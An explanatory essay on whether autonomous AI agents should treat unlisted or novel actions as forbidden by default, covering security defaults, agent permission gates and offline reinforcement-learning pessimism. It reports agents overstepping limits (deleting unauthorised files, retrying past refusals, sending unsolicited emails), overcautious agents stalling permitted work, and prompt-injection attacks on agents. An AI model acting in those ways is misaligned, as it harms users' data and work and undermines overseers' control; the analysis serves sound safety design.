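# Should Autonomous AI Agents Treat Unprecedented Situations as Forbidden by Default?

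## What a default for unprecedented situations decides

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps with little supervision. Companies already let such agents write software and manage files within limits written in advance. Those limits never cover every situation an agent will face. A default for unprecedented situations is a standing rule for what the agent should do in the situations they leave out.

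Suppose a manager tells an office agent to tidy a shared drive. The instructions are to delete temporary files and exact duplicates, archive reports more than two years old, and leave the payroll folder alone. The agent finds forty .lgx files, a type the instructions don't mention. Nobody has opened them since 2023. They may be left over from a program the office no longer uses, or they may be the only record of something. The agent could assume it must not touch them, assume it may do what it likes with them, work out what the manager would want, or ask.

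### Defaults and gaps

The default makes no difference for most of the drive, because the instructions already determine what happens to the temporary files and the payroll folder. Deleting the .lgx files is a gap, a case that the agent's permission rules (the written rules on which actions it may take) neither permit nor forbid. The agent must leave these files in place under default-deny, which forbids whatever the rules have not permitted, but may delete them under default-allow, which permits whatever the rules have not forbidden.

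Both ideas come from computer security. A 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, which Levchenko (2017) reprints for students in *Principles*, recommends designs in which "the default situation is lack of access". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls has an entry for each default for deciding which programs may run on an organisation's machines. One is "deny-all, permit-by-exception" (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-7(5) Authorized Software — Allow-By-Exception*), and the other is "allow-all, deny-by-exception" (reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation).

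*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a formal language by Gelfond and Lobo that has strict rules, which have no exceptions, and defeasible rules, which hold only "normally". In those terms, default-deny is a defeasible rule that actions are normally not permitted, and the manager's instructions are the exceptions to it.

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, lets users choose the default. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the program checks each proposed action against its deny rules, then its ask rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. If nothing matches, the outcome depends on the mode, and the modes include a version of each of the four answers to the .lgx question. The `dontAsk` mode refuses the action, the standard mode asks the user, `bypassPermissions` lets nearly everything through, and `auto`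 approves actions after checking in the background that they fit the request. Deny rules block actions in every mode, as Anthropic notes in its guide to the modes.

How often the default matters depends on how broadly the rules are written. If the manager had said "delete anything nobody has opened since 2023", that permission would have covered the .lgx files and the default would not have applied, even though the manager never had those files in mind. Anthropic warns of the same problem in Claude Code. `devbox run` runs other commands, so a rule that permits it with any ending also permits `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes the contents of the current directory. Even the strictest default would not block that command, because the rule already permits it.

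Denial also leaves open the fallback action, which is what the agent does when it may not proceed. It could skip the .lgx files and carry on, stop the whole job, or write to the manager and wait. Moving the files to a folder marked "unsure" also needs permission, even though it seems cautious, and some program may expect to find the files where they were. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that a blocked agent ask for the specific thing that is missing, run one limited check, or hand over to a person.

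*AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, has four settings for what happens after it refuses access. In one, the agent suggests a way around the blocked resource or asks the user how to proceed. In another, called YOLO, the agent retries until it has the permissions it lacked, without involving the user. *AC4A* describes this setting as not secure at all, apart from its log. A default-deny policy that uses it in effect allows the actions it first refuses and only records them.

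### Three senses of "unprecedented"

People call a situation unprecedented when the state of the world is unlike the model's training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD), when nobody authorised the action, or when the outcome has never happened before. These conditions often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but any one of them can occur alone on the shared drive.

Suppose an in-house program wrote the .lgx files, so nothing like them was in the training data, and the manager told the agent to archive every file more than two years old. Only the state is new, since the agent has permission to move the files and an old file in the archive is an ordinary result.

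Now suppose the forty files are plain spreadsheets, and the agent deletes them because they look stale. Spreadsheets are common throughout the training data, and people lose them every day, but the agent doesn't have permission to delete these. In another ordinary setting, an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

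In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a test very similar to the shared drive example. They casually asked four coding agents to clean up a directory of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, was the only surviving copy of the passwords to a production system. The request did not mention `.env.old`, and three of the four agents deleted it. The researchers count an action as a violation, regardless of novelty, if it lies outside the set that the user authorised, "explicitly or implicitly", and either changes something or reads something sensitive.

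Sometimes only the outcome is new. Suppose an agent deletes an exact duplicate of a familiar document, as its manager told it to. The payroll program happened to read that copy, so for the first time in the company's history, nobody gets paid.

"Forbid the unprecedented" therefore means something different in each of these cases and has to be enforced differently. Anyone can detect a missing permission by checking a written list. To recognize an unfamiliar state, the agent needs a novelty detector, which labels situations as familiar or unprecedented and sometimes mislabels them. Someone has to predict a new outcome, because it hasn't happened yet when the agent decides. An allowlist (a list of permitted actions, with everything else blocked) would have protected the spreadsheets but not the payroll.

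### Who applies the default

A default can be built into a gate, a separate program that checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a gate that refuses any action no rule permits. Claude Code's permission rules also work from outside the agent. Anthropic points out that instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

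Alternatively, the agent can apply a default to itself, either because its instructions include a line such as "if in doubt, leave the file alone" or because it learned a similar habit in training. Qu and colleagues tested how well this habit works when no text states the boundary. They ran 76 pairs of tasks in Claude Code, identical except that one version stated what the user had consented to. With the GLM-4.6 model, removing the statement raised the share of runs with a violation from 0.0% to 17.1%. The researchers had picked those tasks by hand, and the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they also varied other features of the tasks, so 17.1% is closer to an upper bound than an average.

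The software around the model made a larger difference. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model committed violations in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a framework that stops to ask before continuing. The two products also differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole difference. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up benchmark, found violations in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models, though its designers were searching for tasks that would provoke violations.

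Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared a prompt asking the model to check before sensitive operations with a checkpoint outside the model. They used 144 simulated tasks in personnel and server management, of which 120 were hazardous tasks where the model should stop and 24 were tasks the user had clearly permitted. With the prompt, GPT-4o stopped on 83.3% of the hazardous tasks but completed only one of the 24 permitted ones (4.2%). With the checkpoint, it stopped on 90.0% of the hazardous tasks and completed 91.7% of the permitted ones. Across all seven models, runs with the checkpoint stopped on 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous tasks and completed 75% to 92% of the permitted ones.

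Some of that improvement may not come from the gate. The prompt in the checkpoint runs had an extra line telling the model not to ask again once the user had confirmed, and GPT-4o had stalled because it kept asking for confirmation. Three of the other models completed more permitted tasks with the prompt alone.

An outside gate checks only the actions that pass through it. In Claude Code, a rule against reading a certain file does not stop a script that opens the file itself, unless the user also turns on an operating-system sandbox. A gate also works only if the agent cannot rewrite it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that lets agents edit files inside the user's project without asking but requires confirmation for writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. This arrangement also shows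 that a default can vary by location. The office could let its agent do as it likes in a scratch folder and make it ask everywhere else.

### What each choice costs

Suppose that deleting the .lgx files does harm H with probability p, and otherwise brings a benefit B, such as free disk space. An agent that goes ahead loses pH on average. An agent that refuses loses the benefit in the cases where deletion would have been fine, which comes to (1 − p)B. Refusing is better when pH is larger than (1 − p)B, and that rearranges to

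p > B / (B + H).

If freeing the disk space is worth 1 unit and losing a unique record does 99 units of harm, the threshold is a 1% chance of harm. Above that, the agent should leave the files alone, even though deletion could turn out well nearly 99 times in 100. The core of the case for default-deny therefore requires only that the harm be much larger than the benefit, not that new things are usually dangerous.

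The agent can also ask a mentor, a trusted human or system. Suppose the mentor always gives the right answer, and asking brings a loss of c in time and attention. Asking is then best when c is below both pH and (1 − p)B. With the same B and H, and c = 0.1, the average losses are as follows.

| Chance of harm (p) | Loss from allowing | Loss from denying | Loss from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
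| 0.05% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Allow |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 50% | 49.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Ask |
| 95% | 94.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Deny |

Asking is the best choice when p is between roughly 0.1% and 90%. When the mentor is reliable and the penalty for asking is small, very little is left for either default to decide. If the penalty exceeds 0.99, asking is never worthwhile, whatever p is.

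Horvitz made this comparison in the late 1990s, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put appointments in the calendar. He had the program act only when the probability that the user wanted the action was above a threshold. In the notation used here, that threshold is H / (B + H), or 99% for the .lgx files. When he added the option of asking the user, there were two thresholds. The program did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. LookOut could act on far weaker evidence than an agent that deletes files, because a wrong guess gave the user little more than an unwanted window.

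LookOut took its probability from a classifier initially trained on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. No such sample exists for the .lgx files, because they are unprecedented, so the rival positions disagree first about p. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, favour pessimism. They value poorly known actions at the low end of what the evidence allows, which amounts to a high p wherever the record contains little data. Defenders of default-allow can answer that most odd files on a drive are junk. Those who would rather have the agent use judgement object to a single p for all unprecedented situations, since an agent that finds out which program wrote the files may move p close to zero or one.

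H is also in dispute. If the office keeps good backups, the harm might fall from 99 to 4, which raises the threshold from 1% to 20%. B has to include any loss caused by refusing, such as orders that stop arriving because the disk is full while the agent waits. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give a reason to expect companies to underestimate H. Companies notice the friction of a pause at once, while the harm from an unauthorised action comes later and is hard to trace.

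For one question about forty files, c is small. But a manager with 200 agents that each ask ten questions a day has 2,000 to answer and will probably stop reading them carefully, and then the mentor is no longer reliable either. The formula also applies only if the job can wait for the reply.

This calculation applies only after something has flagged the gap. An agent that takes the .lgx files for temporary files will delete them under any default, even if the office has exactly the right values for p, H and c, because the agent believes it has permission. That may be a simple mistake. But if training rewards the agent for finished jobs, and a refusal leaves the job unfinished, default-deny gives it an incentive to label the files "temporary".

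## The case for default-deny from computer security

Security engineers have recommended default-deny since the 1960s, mainly because of how people find out about mistakes. They don't claim that most unlisted requests are dangerous, and their main argument applies even when nobody can estimate p, the probability of harm.

### Permission rather than exclusion

Saltzer wrote in 1974 that protection should rest on permission (default-deny) rather than exclusion (default-allow). A year later, Saltzer and Schroeder named this principle "fail-safe defaults" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

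Saltzer and Schroeder observe that some objects in a large system will get too little thought. The default governs those objects, so the designer's choice of default determines what happens to things nobody considered.

They also compare the effects of a mistake in each kind of system. Suppose an administrator mistypes an entry in the rules for the payroll folder. In a system that works by permission, the error probably locks out the payroll clerk, who complains within the hour. In a system that works by exclusion, it probably leaves the folder open to the whole office, and nobody complains because people doing ordinary work don't try to open folders they don't need. A wrong refusal can therefore do more harm per day but less harm in total. If it does 10 units of harm a day and ends after one day, the total is 10, while a wrong grant that does 1 unit a day for a month does 30.

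Jiten Oswal and John Cadeddu of Aurite AI, which sells a gate for agents, report a silent failure of their own in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*. A component that was supposed to verify records verified nothing for fifty days. It kept reporting that it was ready because its health signal depended on the absence of errors, and a component that does nothing produces no errors.

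Saltzer and Schroeder describe their design principles, including fail-safe defaults, as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be sound, but it needs careful review.

### How firewalls and allowlists handle an unlisted request

A firewall controls the traffic between networks. Some firewalls compare traffic with a list of rules, in order, until one matches, as Radack explains in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (2009). Suppose an office has three rules. Rule 1 lets staff computers reach websites, rule 2 lets the mail server exchange mail, and rule 3 blocks everything else. Someone installs a video-call program that sends a kind of traffic the office has never used. The traffic matches neither rule 1 nor rule 2, so rule 3 blocks the call and logs where the traffic came from. If the office wants video calls, an administrator adds a rule allowing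 them above rule 3.

The US Defense Department requires firewalls to end with a rule that denies any traffic not already allowed. STIG Viewer's *Firewall Security Requirements Guide* (2014) gives `deny ip any any log` as an example, and STIG Viewer's *The firewall must deny network communications traffic by default* (2025) applies the same default to inbound and outbound traffic.

Allowlists for programs work similarly. When a user opens a program, the allowlisting software can compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes whenever the file's contents change, and look for it on the list. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US standards institute, uses "graylist" for items that nobody has yet established as good or bad, which are gaps in the sense used here. Depending on its mode, the software blocks such a program, asks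 the user, or runs it. In audit mode, it runs everything and keeps a log, so that an organisation can see what default-deny would have blocked before switching it on.

Neither mechanism needs a novelty detector, but someone still has to decide what counts as a match. If the allowlist identifies programs by filename, an attacker can give a malicious file the name of a common program. If it identifies them by hash, every security update looks like an unknown program, and Sedgewick and colleagues warn that the allowlisting software may block it. Organisations can avoid this by trusting everything that a given publisher or update service installs, but the list then includes programs that nobody in the organisation has examined.

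A list of known bad programs can't stop new attacks, because someone has to identify an attack before adding it to the list. The US National Security Agency's factsheet *Why use Application Whitelisting?* points out that malware developers keep modifying their programs to avoid detection, and that many attacks use previously unknown weaknesses. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had already called security a "negative kind of requirement", since the system must prevent all unauthorised use. To prove that it does, its designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. An allowlist blocks every program that isn't on it, so it stops an unknown malicious program even if nobody anticipated it.

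### Official advice and its results

Official advice supports default-deny more firmly for networks than for programs. Radack says that organisations should generally block all traffic their policy does not expressly permit. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommend program allowlists for specialised machines at high risk. They recommend that ordinary centrally managed offices do a risk assessment first, and they consider allowlisting generally infeasible on home and small-office computers without central management. They also say organisations should expect to need dedicated staff to maintain the list.

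According to *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012), by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber security agency, at least 85% of the intrusions ASD responded to in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques that four measures together would have mitigated. The measures were program allowlisting, updating applications, updating operating systems and limiting administrator accounts. The figure therefore doesn't show what allowlisting achieves alone. It is also the agency's judgement of its own past cases, not a comparison of organisations with and without the measures.

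More than a decade later, many Australian government bodies still fall short. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports that 48% of the federal bodies it surveyed met the required level for controlling which programs run, up from 36% a year earlier but down from 57% the year before that. The drop from 57% came after ASD tightened the standard in November 2023. Attackers were increasingly using legitimate programs already on the machine, a technique known as living off the land. An allowlist doesn't stop attackers from misusing the programs it permits, so ASD began to require a list of forbidden programs at this level as well, along with a yearly review of the rules.

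### Sapien writes rules for each task

Permission rules are harder to write for an agent than for a firewall, because the same action can be right in one task and theft in another. An agent should send money if the user asks it to refund the person who paid them last week, but not if the user asks for a summary of the inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, address this by writing new rules for every task.

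Before the agent starts, a separate language model writes the rules using only the user's request and the documentation of the available tools. This keeps the rule-writing model from reading instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page for the agent to read (prompt injection). A gate then checks each proposed action against the rules and the agent's previous actions. For the refund, the agent must first list the user's transactions, and may then send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in last week's records. If the gate refuses an action, it reports which check failed, and the agent can try something else without interrupting the user.

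Sometimes the request doesn't reveal what the task involves. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien at first permits only fetching the list, then writes the remaining rules based on what the list contains. In one test, the to-do list was in an email, and one of the tasks was to reply. A simple allowlist of tools caused the task to fail because it had ruled out sending email, which the user hadn't asked for. Sapien waited for the list and then permitted an email only to the person who had sent it.

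Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo, a set of 97 short office, travel and banking tasks, and on Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools. To test security, they assumed the worst case, in which an attacker already controls the agent and can fool any language model that reads material the attacker has touched. They checked whether the rules still allowed any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal.

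| Test | Attacks ruled out by a tool allowlist | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on 20 tasks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

An agent with no rules scores 0% under these assumptions. The gap between the allowlist and Sapien is wider on Toolathlon because the researchers designed those attacks to use tools that the task requires.

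The rules only slightly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without rules, depending on the model. In 80 runs on the smaller Toolathlon set, they completed 43 tasks, compared with 45 without rules. Agents under Sapien were also slower, taking 679 seconds per task on the full Toolathlon set, compared with 548 without rules.

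More than 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of what the agent read or wrote. For example, one of the attackers' goals was to change a job candidate's rejection to "strong hire" in a summary the user had requested. A rule can restrict which file the agent writes to, but it is hard to write a rule that distinguishes an honest summary from a false one.

Two choices in the test favour Sapien. The researchers assumed that the model writing the rules does so faithfully, and they removed a tool that runs arbitrary Python code from every agent on Toolathlon. Checking a rule about what code will do requires analysing the code, which is harder than checking who receives a payment. The results therefore provide little evidence about coding agents, which routinely run code.

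### What a refusal reveals

The argument from detection assumes that the person who is refused will complain. Sapien sends refusals to the agent, so the user may learn only that a task failed. A mistaken rule is also discarded when the task it was written for ends.

When an agent attempts a kind of action that Oswal and Cadeddu's system has no definition for, the gate refuses it and records the attempt so that an operator can see it and define the action. The rules can then permit or forbid it. In their words, "the refusal and the discovery are the same event." Under default-allow, the action would go ahead. A system could still log it, but there would be no refusal to draw attention to the missing rule.

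They add that an agent retries most persistently at this point, whereas a person who gets an error message reads it and stops. The system keeps only one row for each organisation and type of action, because storing every attempt could let an agent stuck in a loop fill the table. The row holds the names of the action's parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep.

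Oswal and Cadeddu have only a few private pilots and report no measured outcomes, but Sapien's tests give some evidence about retries. On Toolathlon, agents whose allowlist lacked a tool they thought they needed kept trying until they reached a limit of 200 retries. On AgentDojo, agents hardly retried. They could see the allowlist in their prompt, and it had to block only one call across all four models. So agents don't always persist after a refusal, and the shorter AgentDojo tasks may also have given them less reason to retry.

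### How far the analogy holds

Security engineers assume an adversary, which raises p. If odd files turn up on a drive by accident, p is the share of such files that someone still needs. But an attacker who can choose which unlisted request to make will choose a harmful one, so p for that request is close to 1, even if harmful requests are rare overall. The assumption of an adversary holds for any agent that reads outside email or web pages. It doesn't hold for the .lgx files, which nobody planted. Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of protection also excludes features that only prevent mistakes.

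Even so, part of their case also applies to honest mistakes. Their principle of least privilege gives each program only the access its job requires, and they recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. Agents can also find gaps without an attacker's help. Tiffany and colleagues cite a web agent that encountered a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

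Blocking unlisted traffic does little harm if a firewall's rules already allow everything the organisation needs. Radack justifies blocking all other traffic on the ground that the organisation doesn't need it, which sets the benefit B to zero in the earlier calculation. Practitioners disagree about how often that traffic really is unneeded. Securosis, a security research firm, suggested that companies with overgrown firewall rules wipe them, switch to default-deny and wait for people to complain. Several readers replied that this wouldn't work in their environments, and the firm added caveats about business-critical applications.

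How much a refusal disrupts an agent's work depends largely on whether there is another way to do the job. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien refused about two actions per task, and agents got past 84% of the refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, it refused only 54 actions in 388 runs, but the agent made a permitted call after just 17 of them, and 11 of the 20 affected runs failed. Most of those refusals blocked the action the task was meant to perform, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to do it. A gate can also break down, and Oswal and Cadeddu accept that if theirs becomes unreachable, every agent behind it has to stop.

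The analogy is weakest in its assumption that someone can list the actions to permit. A firewall compares a few fields in each packet, and an administrator can build a program allowlist by scanning a clean machine. An agent composes each email and command as it goes, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance, and a general-purpose agent may need almost any of them for some task. Sedgewick and colleagues consider allowlists more practical on machines with a consistent workload, which a general-purpose agent lacks.

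Defenders of default-deny can reply that a single task needs only a few actions, so a model can write a manageable list of permitted actions for each task. Rules written this way from the manager's instructions would protect the .lgx files. Sapien's results support this reply for tasks whose steps a model can largely foresee from the request. The rule-writing model still has to judge what the user wants, but it does so before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written.

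Sapien also writes its rules before anyone knows what will go wrong. In one test, the rules required a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury". Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a task can fail when a tool breaks and the agent needs a workaround that the rules didn't foresee. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" causes the opposite problem, because Sapien then writes broad rules that permit almost anything an inbox might call for.

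## The case for default-deny from offline reinforcement learning

Security engineers distrust unlisted actions partly because an attacker may have chosen them. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning arrive at a similar rule because, even without an attacker, a learner searching for the best action tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated.

In reinforcement learning, a program uses rewards to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It usually learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed record of someone else's actions, the states they were taken in, the rewards, and the states that followed. For example, a hospital may have ten years of treatment records but won't let a program test doses on patients to fill gaps in them. The office agent would be in the same position if it had to learn tidying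 from logs of what the staff had done with their files.

### Why missing actions look good

The learner estimates the value of each action, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterward. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and a learner that picks the highest tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose each of five actions gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so each has a true value of 0.5, and the record contains one try of each. There is a 97% chance that at least one try gave a reward of 1, in which case the learner will estimate that action's value at 1, twice its true value. With a thousand tries of each action, the highest estimate would be only slightly too high.

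In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this problem spurious correlation. The learner's choice of action and the errors in its estimates depend on the same data, so the estimates can be right on average for every action and still be badly wrong for the action it picks. Rarely tried actions cause most of these errors because their estimates vary most.

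Longer tasks make the problem worse. The value of an action includes the value of the best action in the next state, and the record may contain no example of that next action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the neural network then extrapolates an estimate, which nothing in the data corrects. If the estimate is too high, the error spreads to the estimates for earlier steps. A program that could act would try the action, get a lower reward than estimated and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action.

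These errors can be enormous. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained agents on records of the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, then compared the value each method predicted with the reward its policy actually earned. A common precaution is to train several estimators and use the lowest estimate. On one dataset, the prediction was still too high by about 26 trillion with two estimators and by 885,000 with twenty.

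### Lower confidence bounds

Jin and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. They score each action by its lower confidence bound, which is its average reward in the record minus a margin of error. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the record contains 1,000 tries of action A and four of action B. For an action with n tries, a standard margin of error is

margin = √(ln(40) / 2n).

The true average lies within this margin of the observed one with at least 95% probability.

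| Action | Tries | Average reward | Margin | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.043 | 0.557 | 0.643 |
| B | 4 | 0.9 | 0.679 | 0.221 | 1.579 (so at most 1) |

Action B has the higher average. It also has the higher upper bound, which programs that can still experiment often use to decide what to explore. Action A has the higher lower bound, but B may still be good. If B kept averaging 0.9, its lower bound would overtake A's on the 16th try, but an offline learner can't make the twelve more tries needed.

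Similar arithmetic applies to the .lgx files. With the earlier figures, deletion was worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below 1%. If the office has no record of deleting comparable files, the data are consistent with any chance of harm up to 100%, and a pessimistic agent leaves the files alone. The office would need a record of 299 harmless deletions in a row to bring the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm below 1%. With good backups, which raised the threshold to 20%, it would need 14.

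For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards from the last step and subtract a penalty Γ from the estimated value of every action a in every state s:

pessimistic value(s, a) = estimated value(s, a) − Γ(s, a).

The penalty has to be large enough to cover the estimation error everywhere, with high probability. In the simplest case it shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, like the margin above. Jin and colleagues prove that the resulting policy then falls short of the best possible policy by at most

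2 × the expected sum of Γ along the path that the best policy would take.

*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a short argument for why such a guarantee is possible. The learner picks the policy with the highest lower bound on its value. That policy's true value is at least its lower bound, which is at least the best policy's lower bound. The learner therefore loses at most the difference between the best policy's true value and its lower bound.

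If A is the better action, the guarantee limits the loss to twice A's margin, or 0.086. If B is better, the limit is 1.358, which is larger than the whole range of rewards and so rules out no possible loss. The guarantee depends on how well the record covers the best policy, not on how well it covers bad ones. Without pessimism, the usual guarantees require data on every policy the learner might consider, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025). Logs of competent staff are much more likely to cover the best policy than to cover every policy, since competent staff don't try every bad option.

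Jin and colleagues assume that the record comes from the environment in which the agent will act. If the office replaced its payroll program last month, a thousand harmless deletions before then may be weak evidence that another would be safe now.

The lower-bound rule is also not quite default-deny, because it treats refusing as another option with its own value and avoids an unfamiliar action only when the record supports a better alternative. If action A were unavailable and doing nothing were worth 0.1, the rule would choose action B after only four tries, because B's lower bound of 0.221 is higher.

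### Conservative Q-Learning

Counting tries doesn't work when a state is a camera image or a set of joint angles, because the same state hardly ever occurs twice. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, needs no counts. It changes what the network minimises during training:

α × (average Q of the actions the learner favours − average Q of the actions in the record) + ½ × average of (Q − target)².

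Q is the estimated value of an action in a state. The squared term is the ordinary training error, measured against the reward plus the estimated value of what follows. The term in brackets lowers the estimates of actions that currently look good and raises the estimates of actions in the record. These effects roughly cancel for an action that has a high estimate and appears often in the record, but the term can only lower the estimate of an action missing from the record. α sets the strength of the bracketed term.

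Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the estimated value of the learned policy is no higher than its true value. Their proofs cover simple representations and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. In the hopper test where two estimators overshot by 26 trillion, CQL's prediction was 7.48 too low. A version that lowered estimates without raising those of recorded actions was 156.70 too low, so the amount of pessimism varies a lot even between versions of this one method.

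### MOReL sends the unknown to a halt state

CQL makes unfamiliar actions less attractive, whereas MOReL (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) forbids them, at least during training. MOReL learns a simulator of the environment from recorded data, then trains a policy inside it.

Before that training starts, a detector sorts every pair of a state and an action into known and unknown. In the theory, a pair counts as known only if there is a guarantee that the simulator predicts its outcome to within a set tolerance. Pairs that the simulator predicts correctly, but without a guarantee, count as unknown. As with an allowlist, the burden of proof is on permission. The simulator then follows these rules:

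- If the pair is unknown, the next state is HALT.
- In HALT, the agent receives a reward of −κ at every step and can never leave.
- Otherwise, the simulator predicts the next state and the agent receives the ordinary reward.

In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same record, each with different starting weights and the data in a different order. MOReL treats a pair as unknown if any two networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. Unlike a firewall, it therefore needs a novelty detector, and somebody has to choose the threshold.

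They prove that a policy's score in this simulator can exceed its real score only by an amount that depends on the simulator's errors in the states it treats as known. The price is a possible loss when the best policy would have gone through unknown territory. That part of the loss is at most

(2 × R / (1 − γ)) × the expected value of γ^T,

where R is the largest possible reward, T is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair, and γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which each further step of delay discounts a reward. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ^T is 0.90 if the best policy reaches the unknown after ten steps, but less than 0.01 if it does so after 500. Forbidding the unknown therefore costs most when a good policy would need it early.

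When Kidambi and colleagues left out the halt state, policies for three of their four simulated robots improved at first and then often got worse after a few hundred rounds of training, because they had begun to exploit errors in the simulator. With the halt state, they improved steadily. Still, the version without the halt state often did as well as the best methods of the time that used no simulator.

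The halt state exists only in the simulator. The finished policy has learned to avoid unknown states, but nothing checks its actions after deployment. If a new file type or an outside disturbance puts it in an unknown state anyway, it still acts, and its training gives no reason to expect the action to be good. An office that wanted default-deny in unknown states would still need a gate to block the policy's actions there.

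Researchers still use the design. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method equivalent to planning with a halt state that gives zero reward instead of a penalty. Zero reward deters an agent only if continuing would bring it more. If every further step of a job has a negative reward, the agent does better by entering an unfamiliar state to end the job early.

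### Sensible behaviour from wrong rewards

The argument so far depends on the recorded rewards being right. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the rewards are wrong. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on simulated robot tasks. In some runs they replaced every reward with zero, in others with a random number, and in others with the negative of the true reward.

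The hopper's true reward function rewards it for staying upright and moving forward. The negated version penalises both, so an agent that simply maximised it would do best to fall over at once. The table gives the average number of steps before the robot fell, up to a limit of 1,000, for CQL and for ATAC, a provably pessimistic algorithm. The walker is a similar robot with two legs.

| Robot and algorithm | In the record | True rewards | All zero | Random | Negated |
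|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ATAC | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, CQL | 457 | 851 | 595 | 447 | 962 |
| Walker, ATAC | 840 | 977 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, CQL | 840 | 991 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

ATAC kept both robots upright whatever the rewards were. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. An episode ends when the robot falls, so the long episodes in the data are those in which it stayed up. A sufficiently pessimistic learner in effect maximises the rewards it was given while staying within what the data covers. To do that for 1,000 steps, the hopper has to stay upright.

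The effect disappears without the right kind of record. The half-cheetah, another simulated robot, can't end an episode by falling, so every episode in its record lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot does. Agents trained on that record with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behaviour they had learned from. Wrong rewards also did more damage when the record mixed many different policies, because an agent could then stay within the record in many ways. More varied data, which most researchers in the field want, can therefore make an agent more dependent on correct rewards. The effect also requires a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, and CQL apparently wasn't pessimistic enough on the walker.

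Two features of the experiment make the result look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the hopper and walker records before training on wrong rewards, because otherwise falling would have counted as familiar. On a hopper record of random movements, ATAC with true rewards stayed up for 79 steps when the record included the falls and for 567 when it didn't. With negated rewards and no falls, it stayed up for 959 steps. The researchers also set the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward. To do this, they tested agents in the real environment and scored them with the true reward, which a designer who had only the wrong reward couldn't do.

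They also tried the same idea as a safety measure. They removed every unsafe step from records of simulated vehicles and ran ATAC and a similar algorithm on the rest without any other change. Overall, the agents did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, but on one circling task ATAC's safety cost was 4.45, compared with 1.05 for the best specialised method.

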